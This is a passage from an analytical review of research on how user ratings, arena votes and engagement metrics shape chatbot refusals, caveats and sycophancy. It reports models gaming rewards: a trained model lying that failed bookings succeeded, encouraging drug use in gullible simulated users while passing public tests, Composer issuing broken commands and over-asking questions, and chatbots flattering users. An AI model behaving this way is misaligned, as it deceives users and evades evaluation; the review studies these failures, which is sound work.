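People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the answer, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead relies on the fact that the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. Among near-identical prompts, who gets a refusal is therefore largely random, as in an experiment, and Kireyev compares how often the two groups send another message. For one older model, Koala-13b, the simple comparison suggested that a refusal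 reduced the chance of another message by 21 percentage points. The adjusted estimate was 3 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

The study covers 15 models, some with two groups of users, and 13 of these model-group combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in six it had no clear effect. The largest loss was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The loss fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version, 9.8 for the January 2024 version and practically zero for the later GPT-4.1-mini. The groups of users differed too, so these figures don't establish that newer models refuse more gracefully. GPT-4o, for example, lost 7.6 points per refusal among general users but only 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts.

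Sending another message is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Among GPT-3.5 users who sent risky prompts, refusals appeared to make people more likely to continue, though the estimate was very imprecise. Kireyev found that 78% of the messages with any text that these users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that chose versions by the number of messages would count these as engagement. The study follows users only to their next message, so it can't show whether a refused user comes back the following week.

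Kireyev points out that Pasch makes no comparable causal adjustment. This matters more for the 4-point rating estimate, which compares refusals with normal answers to other prompts, than for arena votes, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Refusals' 4% win rate against normal answers in the arena therefore can't result from people being harder to please on the prompts that were refused.

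The logs are also useful because a proper A/B test of refusals is hard to run deliberately. A company would have to answer some requests that its own policy requires it to refuse, and it has good reason not to. But it may run a version of the test by accident whenever it compares two candidates that refuse at different rates.

### Refusals and competition between companies

Even if no company selects its own candidates on refusals, users can move to a competitor that refuses less. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studies this using Arena votes. It estimates a discrete-choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring how much people value a product's features from the options they choose. The model covers both whether users send a risky prompt and which chatbot they think gives the better response when either might refuse.

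They find that proprietary models give better answers than open-source ones and hold larger market shares, but also refuse more. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for users with risky requests by answering them. Suppose a strong proprietary model would win 60% of comparisons with a weaker open one if both always answered. If it refuses half of all risky requests and wins 10% of the comparisons in which it refuses, it wins 35% of the risky comparisons overall.

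By the same reasoning, Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that if regulators made every model follow the same moderation policy, the open models would lose this advantage and the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones. However, their market shares come from a model of arena votes, not from subscriptions. Arena visitors don't know which model they are voting for and pay nothing to switch, whereas a paying customer may put up with an occasional refusal from an otherwise good chatbot.

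### How arenas let developers choose between variants

Votes affect what a company releases only if the company uses them to choose between versions. Arena makes that easy by letting developers test models before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. It also counted 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Arena published scores only for the versions that developers went on to release.

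Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they also tested Cohere's models. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap between the identical models is well within the margin of error, while the 38-point gap between the two versions is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

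Arena replied that private testing barely inflates ratings. In its own simulation, a developer who submitted 50 identical models and kept the highest-rated one would gain about 11 points with 3,000 votes on each, and less as new votes arrived. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure: with that many votes, chance moves a rating by about 5 points (one standard deviation), and the best of 50 lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The much larger gains in the paper's simulation, of 50 points or more, depend on how different it assumes the variants are.

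*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, separates this luck from real differences between versions and argues that a benchmark should help developers find the better version. This is a good defence of a leaderboard, since a model that voters really do prefer deserves its higher rating. For refusals, caveats and pushback, however, the real differences are what matter, because only they affect how the chosen model behaves. Voters may prefer a version partly because it protects them less.

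The rating-point estimates allow a rough calculation of how much choosing the top-rated variant would affect refusals. Suppose 27 variants differ in their true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and in their rate of ethical refusals with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each extra percentage point of refusals lowers the rating by about 1.6 points, so if refusals are unrelated to everything else voters care about, their correlation with the rating is only −0.08. The top-rated of 27 variants is about 2 standard deviations above the average rating, so its refusal rate would be about 0.16 percentage points below average, say 2.5% instead of 2.66%. The effect would be larger if the variants that refuse more are also preachier in their other answers, which seems fairly likely.

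Votes can also supply training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports another experiment, in which a model was fine-tuned on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard. The experiment didn't measure refusals or pushback.

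The best-known case of a model tailored to Arena is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 an experimental version reached second place on the leaderboard. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and it differed from the one released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

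This case is good evidence that a company will adapt a model to please voters, but weak evidence that voters changed what the public received, because Meta released a different version. We can also learn little from it about safety behaviour, since Meta has not published how often its variants refused requests or corrected users. Willison complains more generally that private testing lets developers submit dozens of variants and publish one score, which gives them a strong incentive to game the system and deprives everyone else of the information in the unpublished scores.

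### What adjusting for style leaves in place

Arena's adjustment for style works by adding terms to the rating formula, so that

log-odds of A beating B = (A's score − B's score) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headers) + …

Fitting this to the votes gives an estimate of how much voters reward length and formatting, and the leaderboard then ranks models with those effects removed. In 2025 Arena also tried a control for sentiment, with terms for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) supports using such controls, because it finds that voters' tastes differ mainly over qualities like readability, length, tone and formatting.

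Neither control removes the penalty for refusing. Refusals tend to be short, so adjusting for length should help them a little, but Pasch still found a 37-point penalty for ethical refusals after making that adjustment. Sentiment is also a poor measure of agreement. One chatbot might tell the man with the cold, warmly and with an encouraging emoji, that he doesn't need antibiotics, while another recommends them in a neutral tone. The sentiment control would lower the first chatbot's rating without removing the second's advantage from agreeing with him.

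Arena could add a term for refusals in the same way. The leaderboard would then stop penalising models for refusing both dangerous and harmless requests, although the penalty for refusing harmless ones is worth keeping. Keeping only that penalty would require judging whether each prompt is dangerous. A developer choosing between its own variants could also still use the unadjusted votes.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

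Pasch's categories don't include pushback, so an answer that corrects the voter and one that agrees with the voter's mistake both count as normal. Arena is also a poor setting for measuring the value of pushback. Its visitors are volunteers, many of them enthusiasts trying out models, and about 86% of the comparisons in Pasch's original data involved a single question. Visitors also vote before they can find out whether the advice was good.

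Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring pushback by studying real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that an exchange could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which risked distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. This happened most often through sycophantic validation, such as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them when it might have questioned that belief.

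The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't simply because people rate relationship advice more generously than help with code.

This suggests, but doesn't establish, that users were rewarding the validation. The rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a version in which Claude disagreed. People who confide in a chatbot at length may be more attached to it and rate it highly whatever it says. Also, only a self-selected minority of users rate conversations. Randomised studies can better test whether agreement itself causes the approval.

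The ratings were different where the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then regretted it gave much lower ratings than average, while users who had come to hold a false belief gave higher ratings than average. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for in the first group. Still, someone who now firmly believes in a conspiracy has no reason to blame the chatbot for it, and the contrast fits the idea that ratings can fall when users notice a harm but stay the same or even rise when they don't.

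The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose during the period, particularly after May 2025. This would be expected if Anthropic had been selecting versions that users liked for the wrong reasons, or if users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The share rose gradually, not in a single step when new models appeared. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause, and there is no good way to do so from the data.

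They did test more directly whether one of Anthropic's own selection tools, a preference model (or reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also favours disempowering ones. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best of a growing number of answers. Picking from more answers should have produced more disempowering ones if the preference model favoured them, as users appeared to, and fewer if it scored them lower. The share of disempowering answers did not change substantially in either direction.

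The flat result could hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found when they tested public reward models for sycophancy. The prompts were also artificial, and the AI grader sometimes judged nearly identical answers differently. Even so, the preference model did not show the strong preference that the thumbs data would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Selecting chatbot versions by such a model may therefore discourage pushback less than selecting by raw thumbs-up, though on these prompts it would do little to increase pushback.

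## Experiments with people: why agreement is rewarded

Researchers have tested whether agreement itself wins approval by randomly assigning people to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported three such experiments with 2,405 people.

In the most realistic of these experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had left someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but one was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. On seven-point scales, people with the agreeing version rated its answers 0.46 points higher than the other group did, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher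 (about 13%). They also trusted it more. But they judged themselves about one point more in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had decided that all four posters were in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or said, as the forum had, that the poster was wrong. The replies shifted people's judgements more than the live chats did, perhaps because it is easier to give up a position in an imaginary quarrel. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a reply that took the poster's side.

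One of these experiments also compared a warm, chatty tone with a machine-like one. Agreement raised ratings in both tones, while warmth barely affected them. This helps separate two possible explanations for the result in Naveed and Fain's study, where the accurate chatbot may have lost approval because it disagreed or because it sounded colder.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come entirely from a dislike of being condemned. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* adds a neutral version, made by using a second model to remove validating language from each answer. After discussing a personal situation, 391 people rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and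 on making them feel validated (by 0.73). They rated the two about equally on practical advice and new perspectives, so people reward agreement itself, mainly for how it makes them feel.

### What the 49% figure means

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers, and they report in their summary that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Press accounts of this result differ. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives it as "49 percent more likely", and Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) as "twice as likely".

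The paper's chart shows that the figure is in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human advisers (popular Reddit commenters and professional columnists) endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The chart labels each model with its difference from that 39%, and those differences average 48 points. The models therefore endorsed the action about 87% of the time, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have brought them only to 58%. Briefly's *Chats with sycophantic AI make you less kind to others* gives matching figures of about 40% for people and more than 80% for most models.

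"Twice as likely" is roughly right for general advice, but Semafor applies it to the Reddit disputes, where no such ratio exists. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a third set, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, which had no human comparison. The headline figure of 49 seems to come from pooling these results.

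The 87% also excludes answers that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers, so it explicitly endorsed the user's action in about a quarter of the total. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study reports that models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did under various ways of counting the answers that took no side. It also reports that the tests ran between March and August 2025, so the models are now old.

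### Why agreement looks like good judgement

Participants in the live experiment called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, however, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

People can rate a chatbot higher for agreeing with them without being vain. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she behaved well in an argument. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. If the chatbot agrees with her, she should raise her probability that it is a good judge from 50% to 60%. If it disagrees, she should lower it to 34%. This reasoning is correct, but if she behaved badly, it leads her to mark the chatbot down for telling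 her so. Disagreement also lowers her probability more than agreement raises it, because she expected a good judge to agree.

The calculation assumes that she doesn't know the chatbot sides with everyone. If she knew, she would learn nothing from its agreement. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested what happens when people are warned. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, using the same eight-round format. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being.

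Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect. The two fuller warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the stated likelihood of returning, each by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Judging from the confidence interval Cheng and colleagues give, agreement raised the likelihood of returning by about 0.3 standard deviations in their live experiment. A warning that lowers it by 0.11 to 0.15 would cancel a third to a half of that increase.

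The warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. The results are compatible with a reduction in certainty of up to 0.2 standard deviations, but even that would undo only about a third of the increase that agreement caused in the earlier experiment. People also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot with a warning as without one. A company that added such a label might therefore slightly weaken the reward for sycophancy in its metrics, but its users would be about as easily swayed as before.

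### Whether the appeal lasts

How people react to one pleasant conversation with a chatbot may not predict how they react to the tenth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week trial with 1,364 people, run by some of the same researchers as the label study. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a chatbot, which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging depending on the group. A fourth group had no chatbot conversations. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where a chatbot that always agrees could do some harm.

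Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic version more helpful than the other two, felt better after using it and were more inclined to follow its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version, although none of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. Users of the sycophantic version preferred friends and family to the chatbot as a source of advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral version (0.19 standard deviations). This difference appeared early and persisted.

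Over three weeks, the trial showed no sign of people tiring of agreement or warming to a chatbot that challenged them, but it didn't let them choose between versions at the end. The 54.6% of people who picked the sycophantic version were in a separate group of 500, who chose after only three exchanges with each version. Someone who has followed a chatbot's bad advice for a year might choose differently.

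People quickly learn to use a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty when they can see whether its answers were right. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played 50 rounds of a quiz about obscure capital cities with an imaginary AI called Marvin. In each round a player could rely on Marvin's answer, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. The game then told them how they had done. When Marvin sounded unsure only of its wrong answers, players relied on the unsure answers 7% of the time in early rounds and about 1% of the time after 20 rounds. By then they relied on 99% of the confident ones.

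Another group saw Marvin give five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the last 30, when Marvin's confidence was reliable again, they made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five needlessly doubtful answers. Overconfidence therefore did players lasting harm. A company might eventually see such harm in its retention figures if users can check the answers, but nobody scores advice about a friendship as right or wrong.

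### How people rate uncertainty

The quiz measured whether people relied on caveats. To find out whether people liked them, Zhou and colleagues examined public collections of human choices between pairs of AI answers. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so raters chose about 47% of the hedged answers. The penalty is small, and part of it may be deserved, because hedged answers are probably more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

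A reward model trained on such choices showed a much larger gap. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The researchers tested it on openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so the gap may be smaller for real answers. Both results come from 2023 or earlier, as do most of the Arena votes in which technical caveats lowered the win rate by about 10 points. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites further research in which hedged wording lowers trust and confident wording raises it even for wrong answers.

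A newer experiment suggests that people respond well to caveats in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers had an AI partner hedge on exactly the turns where it was wrong. People then accepted 34% of its wrong answers, down from 59%. Their acceptance of its correct answers fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that chance could explain.

That required knowing in advance which answers were wrong. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the wrong answers it flagged and by 18 points on correct answers overall. The test was too small for either drop to be statistically clear, but this kind of hedging may have put people off correct answers as much as wrong ones. If a chatbot's caveats are placed that badly, users have good reason to dislike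 them, and a company that removed them would lose little protection. The experiment measured acceptance, so people may still have found the well-placed caveats annoying.

### Partial help instead of a flat refusal

How much a refusal lowers users' ratings depends partly on how the chatbot refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested this with 480 people, who gave 3,840 ratings. Participants were given a motive to adopt for each question. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. The participant then read one of five prepared answers: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of help with something safer, partial help, or a full answer.

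People liked the full answer best, whatever their assigned motive. They rated flat refusals lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Compared with the full answer, partial help lowered these ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and offers of safer help scored between partial help and flat refusals.

An explained refusal gives the user no more of what they asked for than a flat one, so its advantage must come from the way the refusal is worded. Partial help does better still, but it also contains more information, so wording alone can't explain its advantage. It is also not entirely honest. The study defines it as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no mention that anything has been withheld. A user with a good reason for asking may not realise that there is more to know. A company that chose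 versions by user ratings could end up with refusals like these, and a test that looked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would detect almost none of them.

Reward models' rankings conflicted with users' preferences. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. Most ranked responses differently when the input included a malicious motive, and partial help often came last among the refusals. Selecting by reward model could therefore favour the flat refusals that users like least.

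The participants were role-playing, and the questions sounded innocent without the motive. People who really want dangerous instructions may be much less satisfied with a vague answer.

### From survey answers to product metrics

Cheng and colleagues asked participants only once, straight after the conversation, whether they would use the chatbot again, and their answers don't show whether they would actually come back. The three-week trial did record who stayed. About 16% of those with a chatbot dropped out before the last session, with no significant difference between the three versions. But the trial paid people for their time and added a $10 bonus for finishing, which probably mattered more to them than the chatbot's manner. With about 350 recruits per group, it would also usually have missed a difference in dropout rates of less than 8 percentage points, and companies care about much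 smaller differences.

People's engagement didn't match their satisfaction in Naveed and Fain's study either. When discussing policy questions, they exchanged an average of 3.57 messages with the accurate chatbot and 3.38 with the model's default version, a difference well within what chance could produce. Yet they rated their satisfaction with the accurate one 0.64 points lower on a five-point scale. A company choosing between the two by ratings would have dropped the accurate version, even though message counts showed no drop in engagement.

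The same study also tested the default version, which is where a company's candidates usually start. In separate tests, the default validated users in 78% of its answers about personal situations. Two versions instructed to be more agreeable validated them in 94%, but people rated these versions no better than the default. The accurate version validated users in 50%, and people rated it lower. This suggests that a candidate scores worse on product metrics if it agrees less than users are used to, but gains little if it agrees more. If so, selection would do more to keep chatbots as sycophantic as they are now than to make them more so. With only about 50 people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a ratings gain of a third of a point.

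Most conversations are not about personal conflicts, which dilutes the effect further. Suppose one in twenty is, and users rate both versions the same in the rest. The advantage of 0.3 standard deviations shrinks to 0.015 across all conversations. A company would need about 70,000 rated conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual two-sided 5% threshold. A large company could easily collect that many. But this estimate is for a chatbot that always takes the user's side against one that always condemns them. If two candidates took opposite sides in only a tenth of the conversations about personal conflicts, the company would need about seven million rated conversations per version.

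Many people also say they want candour. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey about AI in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Some people act on this preference. When offered a choice of chatbots, 45% did not pick the sycophantic one, and those who picked the challenging one tended to say that its advice was the most objective. A company that released only the most popular version would give this large minority a chatbot they had turned down.

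Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose letting users opt in to a mode that challenges them. The company would judge this mode by later outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a goal. They note that users have complained about chatbots that flatter and chatbots that turned cold, so no single setting is likely to please everyone. An optional mode would suit people who already want to hear that they are wrong, but the choice experiment suggests that most others would leave it off.

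## Experiments that optimise models for user approval

Ratings show which behaviour people reward, but not how a model will change when a developer optimises it for those ratings. Researchers have therefore optimised chatbots for approval and measured how their behaviour changed. Most trained a model on approval and only a few selected among finished answers or versions, so the results are better evidence about training than about choosing what to release.

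### Meta's training on heart reactions

The most informative experiment on a live product comes from Meta, whose Meta AI assistant lets users attach a heart to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, then compared them on real users.

Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. The researchers still preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were more strongly linked to retention. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

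The team trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, 100,000 of which had received one. It combined this with two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. The three versions all used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters generated four answers and was trained on the one that scored best. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

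| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 28% increase is far larger than chance would explain. The margin of error for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%, and this range is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

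According to the paper, helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The differences in score are more meaningful because the helpfulness model is a Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 0.25 between two answers means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. Users therefore gave 28% more hearts to a version that annotators would have found somewhat less helpful.

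Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated, and that their heart model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. They tried to remove such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They eventually left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

Both versions trained on hearts gave unsafe answers about an eighth more often than the version trained without them. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the safety test contained, but with 1,000 prompts, a gap this size would often arise by chance. Tripling the weight on hearts made no further difference to safety. Some of the loss may have come from adding a third objective, which reduced safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 27% at the lower heart weight and 23% at the higher one. The version with a heart weight of 0.1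 also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, as one would expect if training had made all refusals a little rarer.

The experiment did not measure pushback. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it created little incentive for the chatbot to correct a mistaken user.

### Why the model kept saying goodbye

Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

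The chatbot also began to say goodbye at the wrong time. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts rewards the farewell whether it prompted the heart or merely coincided with it. The most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and repeated its farewells to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. A company that judged chatbots by messages per conversation might have considered this a failure, even though it was a success when measured by hearts.

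Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for heart reactions only when its answer also scores well on helpfulness. This should allow the model to say goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it from doing so at other times.

The researchers also propose using the heart model to decide which finished versions to release. They had it score the answers of ten earlier models, none trained on hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in those models' A/B tests. Meta could therefore block any candidate likely to lose hearts before users saw it. The researchers recommend doing this only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety, because the heart score alone mainly rewards a positive tone.

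Those other checks would block a candidate that had become unsafe, but they would not reinstate a safe one rejected for its low heart score. Suppose a company notices that its chatbot has stopped refusing some dangerous requests and trains a new version that refuses them. The heart model may score the new version lower because of those refusals, and a strict rule against any drop in the heart score would then block its release. The company could avoid this by leaving dangerous prompts out of the heart scoring.

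If Meta had chosen among the three versions by hearts alone, it would have picked the one with a weight of 0.3, but the researchers thought 0.1 struck a better balance.

### Choosing replies by engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early live experiment on the app. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one the user saw. This method selects replies rather than versions of a chatbot, and it doesn't retrain the chatbot.

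The reward model was trained on what users did after earlier replies. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, a second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and a third whether both would happen. Each version was tested on a different group of new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
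|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Replies chosen to keep people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A company that uses message counts as a proxy for retention could therefore choose a version that retains fewer users than the alternatives.

In the same experiment, choosing from eight replies instead of four made conversations 6.9% longer, and choosing from sixteen instead of four made them 13.6% longer, about twice the gain. The selection formula gives a ratio of 1.9, so best-of-N selection worked on a live product much as the theory predicts, at least for the behaviour it targeted.

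Irvine and colleagues found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. A safety check that takes a second to run would shorten conversations by 3% even if it never changed a reply. The researchers did not measure refusals or disagreement.

### When the metric rewards caution

User feedback can also make a model more cautious. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so Cursor trained the model on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

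0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The real reward was more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

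A similar reward produced too much caution in Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, after tests for serious regressions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could avoid a bad score by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, so it learned to ask more questions and edit less. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage unnecessary ones. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

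Composer also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid commands. Cursor now counts those examples as failures. In an A/B test, the training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%.

Both Cursor models learned from user behaviour, so they are examples of training, though Composer also had a release test. Their training rewarded caution because doing nothing scored higher than a bad result, though lower than a good one. In Meta's data an answer either got a heart or didn't, so a refusal could never score higher than a harmful answer that got no heart. A company that wants user feedback to favour justified refusals would need to penalise harmful answers, which users often can't identify.

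Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in artificial tests, because people trying to get work done notice when it goes wrong. This is plausible for code, which often fails soon after a bad edit. It is much less plausible when a chatbot wrongly recommends antibiotics for a cold, because the user recovers anyway and may not notice that the advice was bad.

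### Simulated users who reward harm

Experimenters can't ethically train a chatbot to encourage real people's drug use, so studies of serious harm use simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations covered therapy-style support, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

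In the booking conversations, the model's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see this and gave poor ratings when told. After a few rounds of training, the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful under this training.

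In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harm. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and gave sensible ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the first group and give appropriate advice to everyone else. Training did not change its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

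Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, as much as 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings. But the trained model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

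The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users do so. It shows that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit such users, even if they are rare. Selecting between versions is much less likely to produce this behaviour, because one of the candidates would already have to treat gullible users differently. The study did include one selection step. From each training run, the researchers evaluated the saved version with the highest simulated satisfaction, as they thought a company would.

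### Competing for an audience

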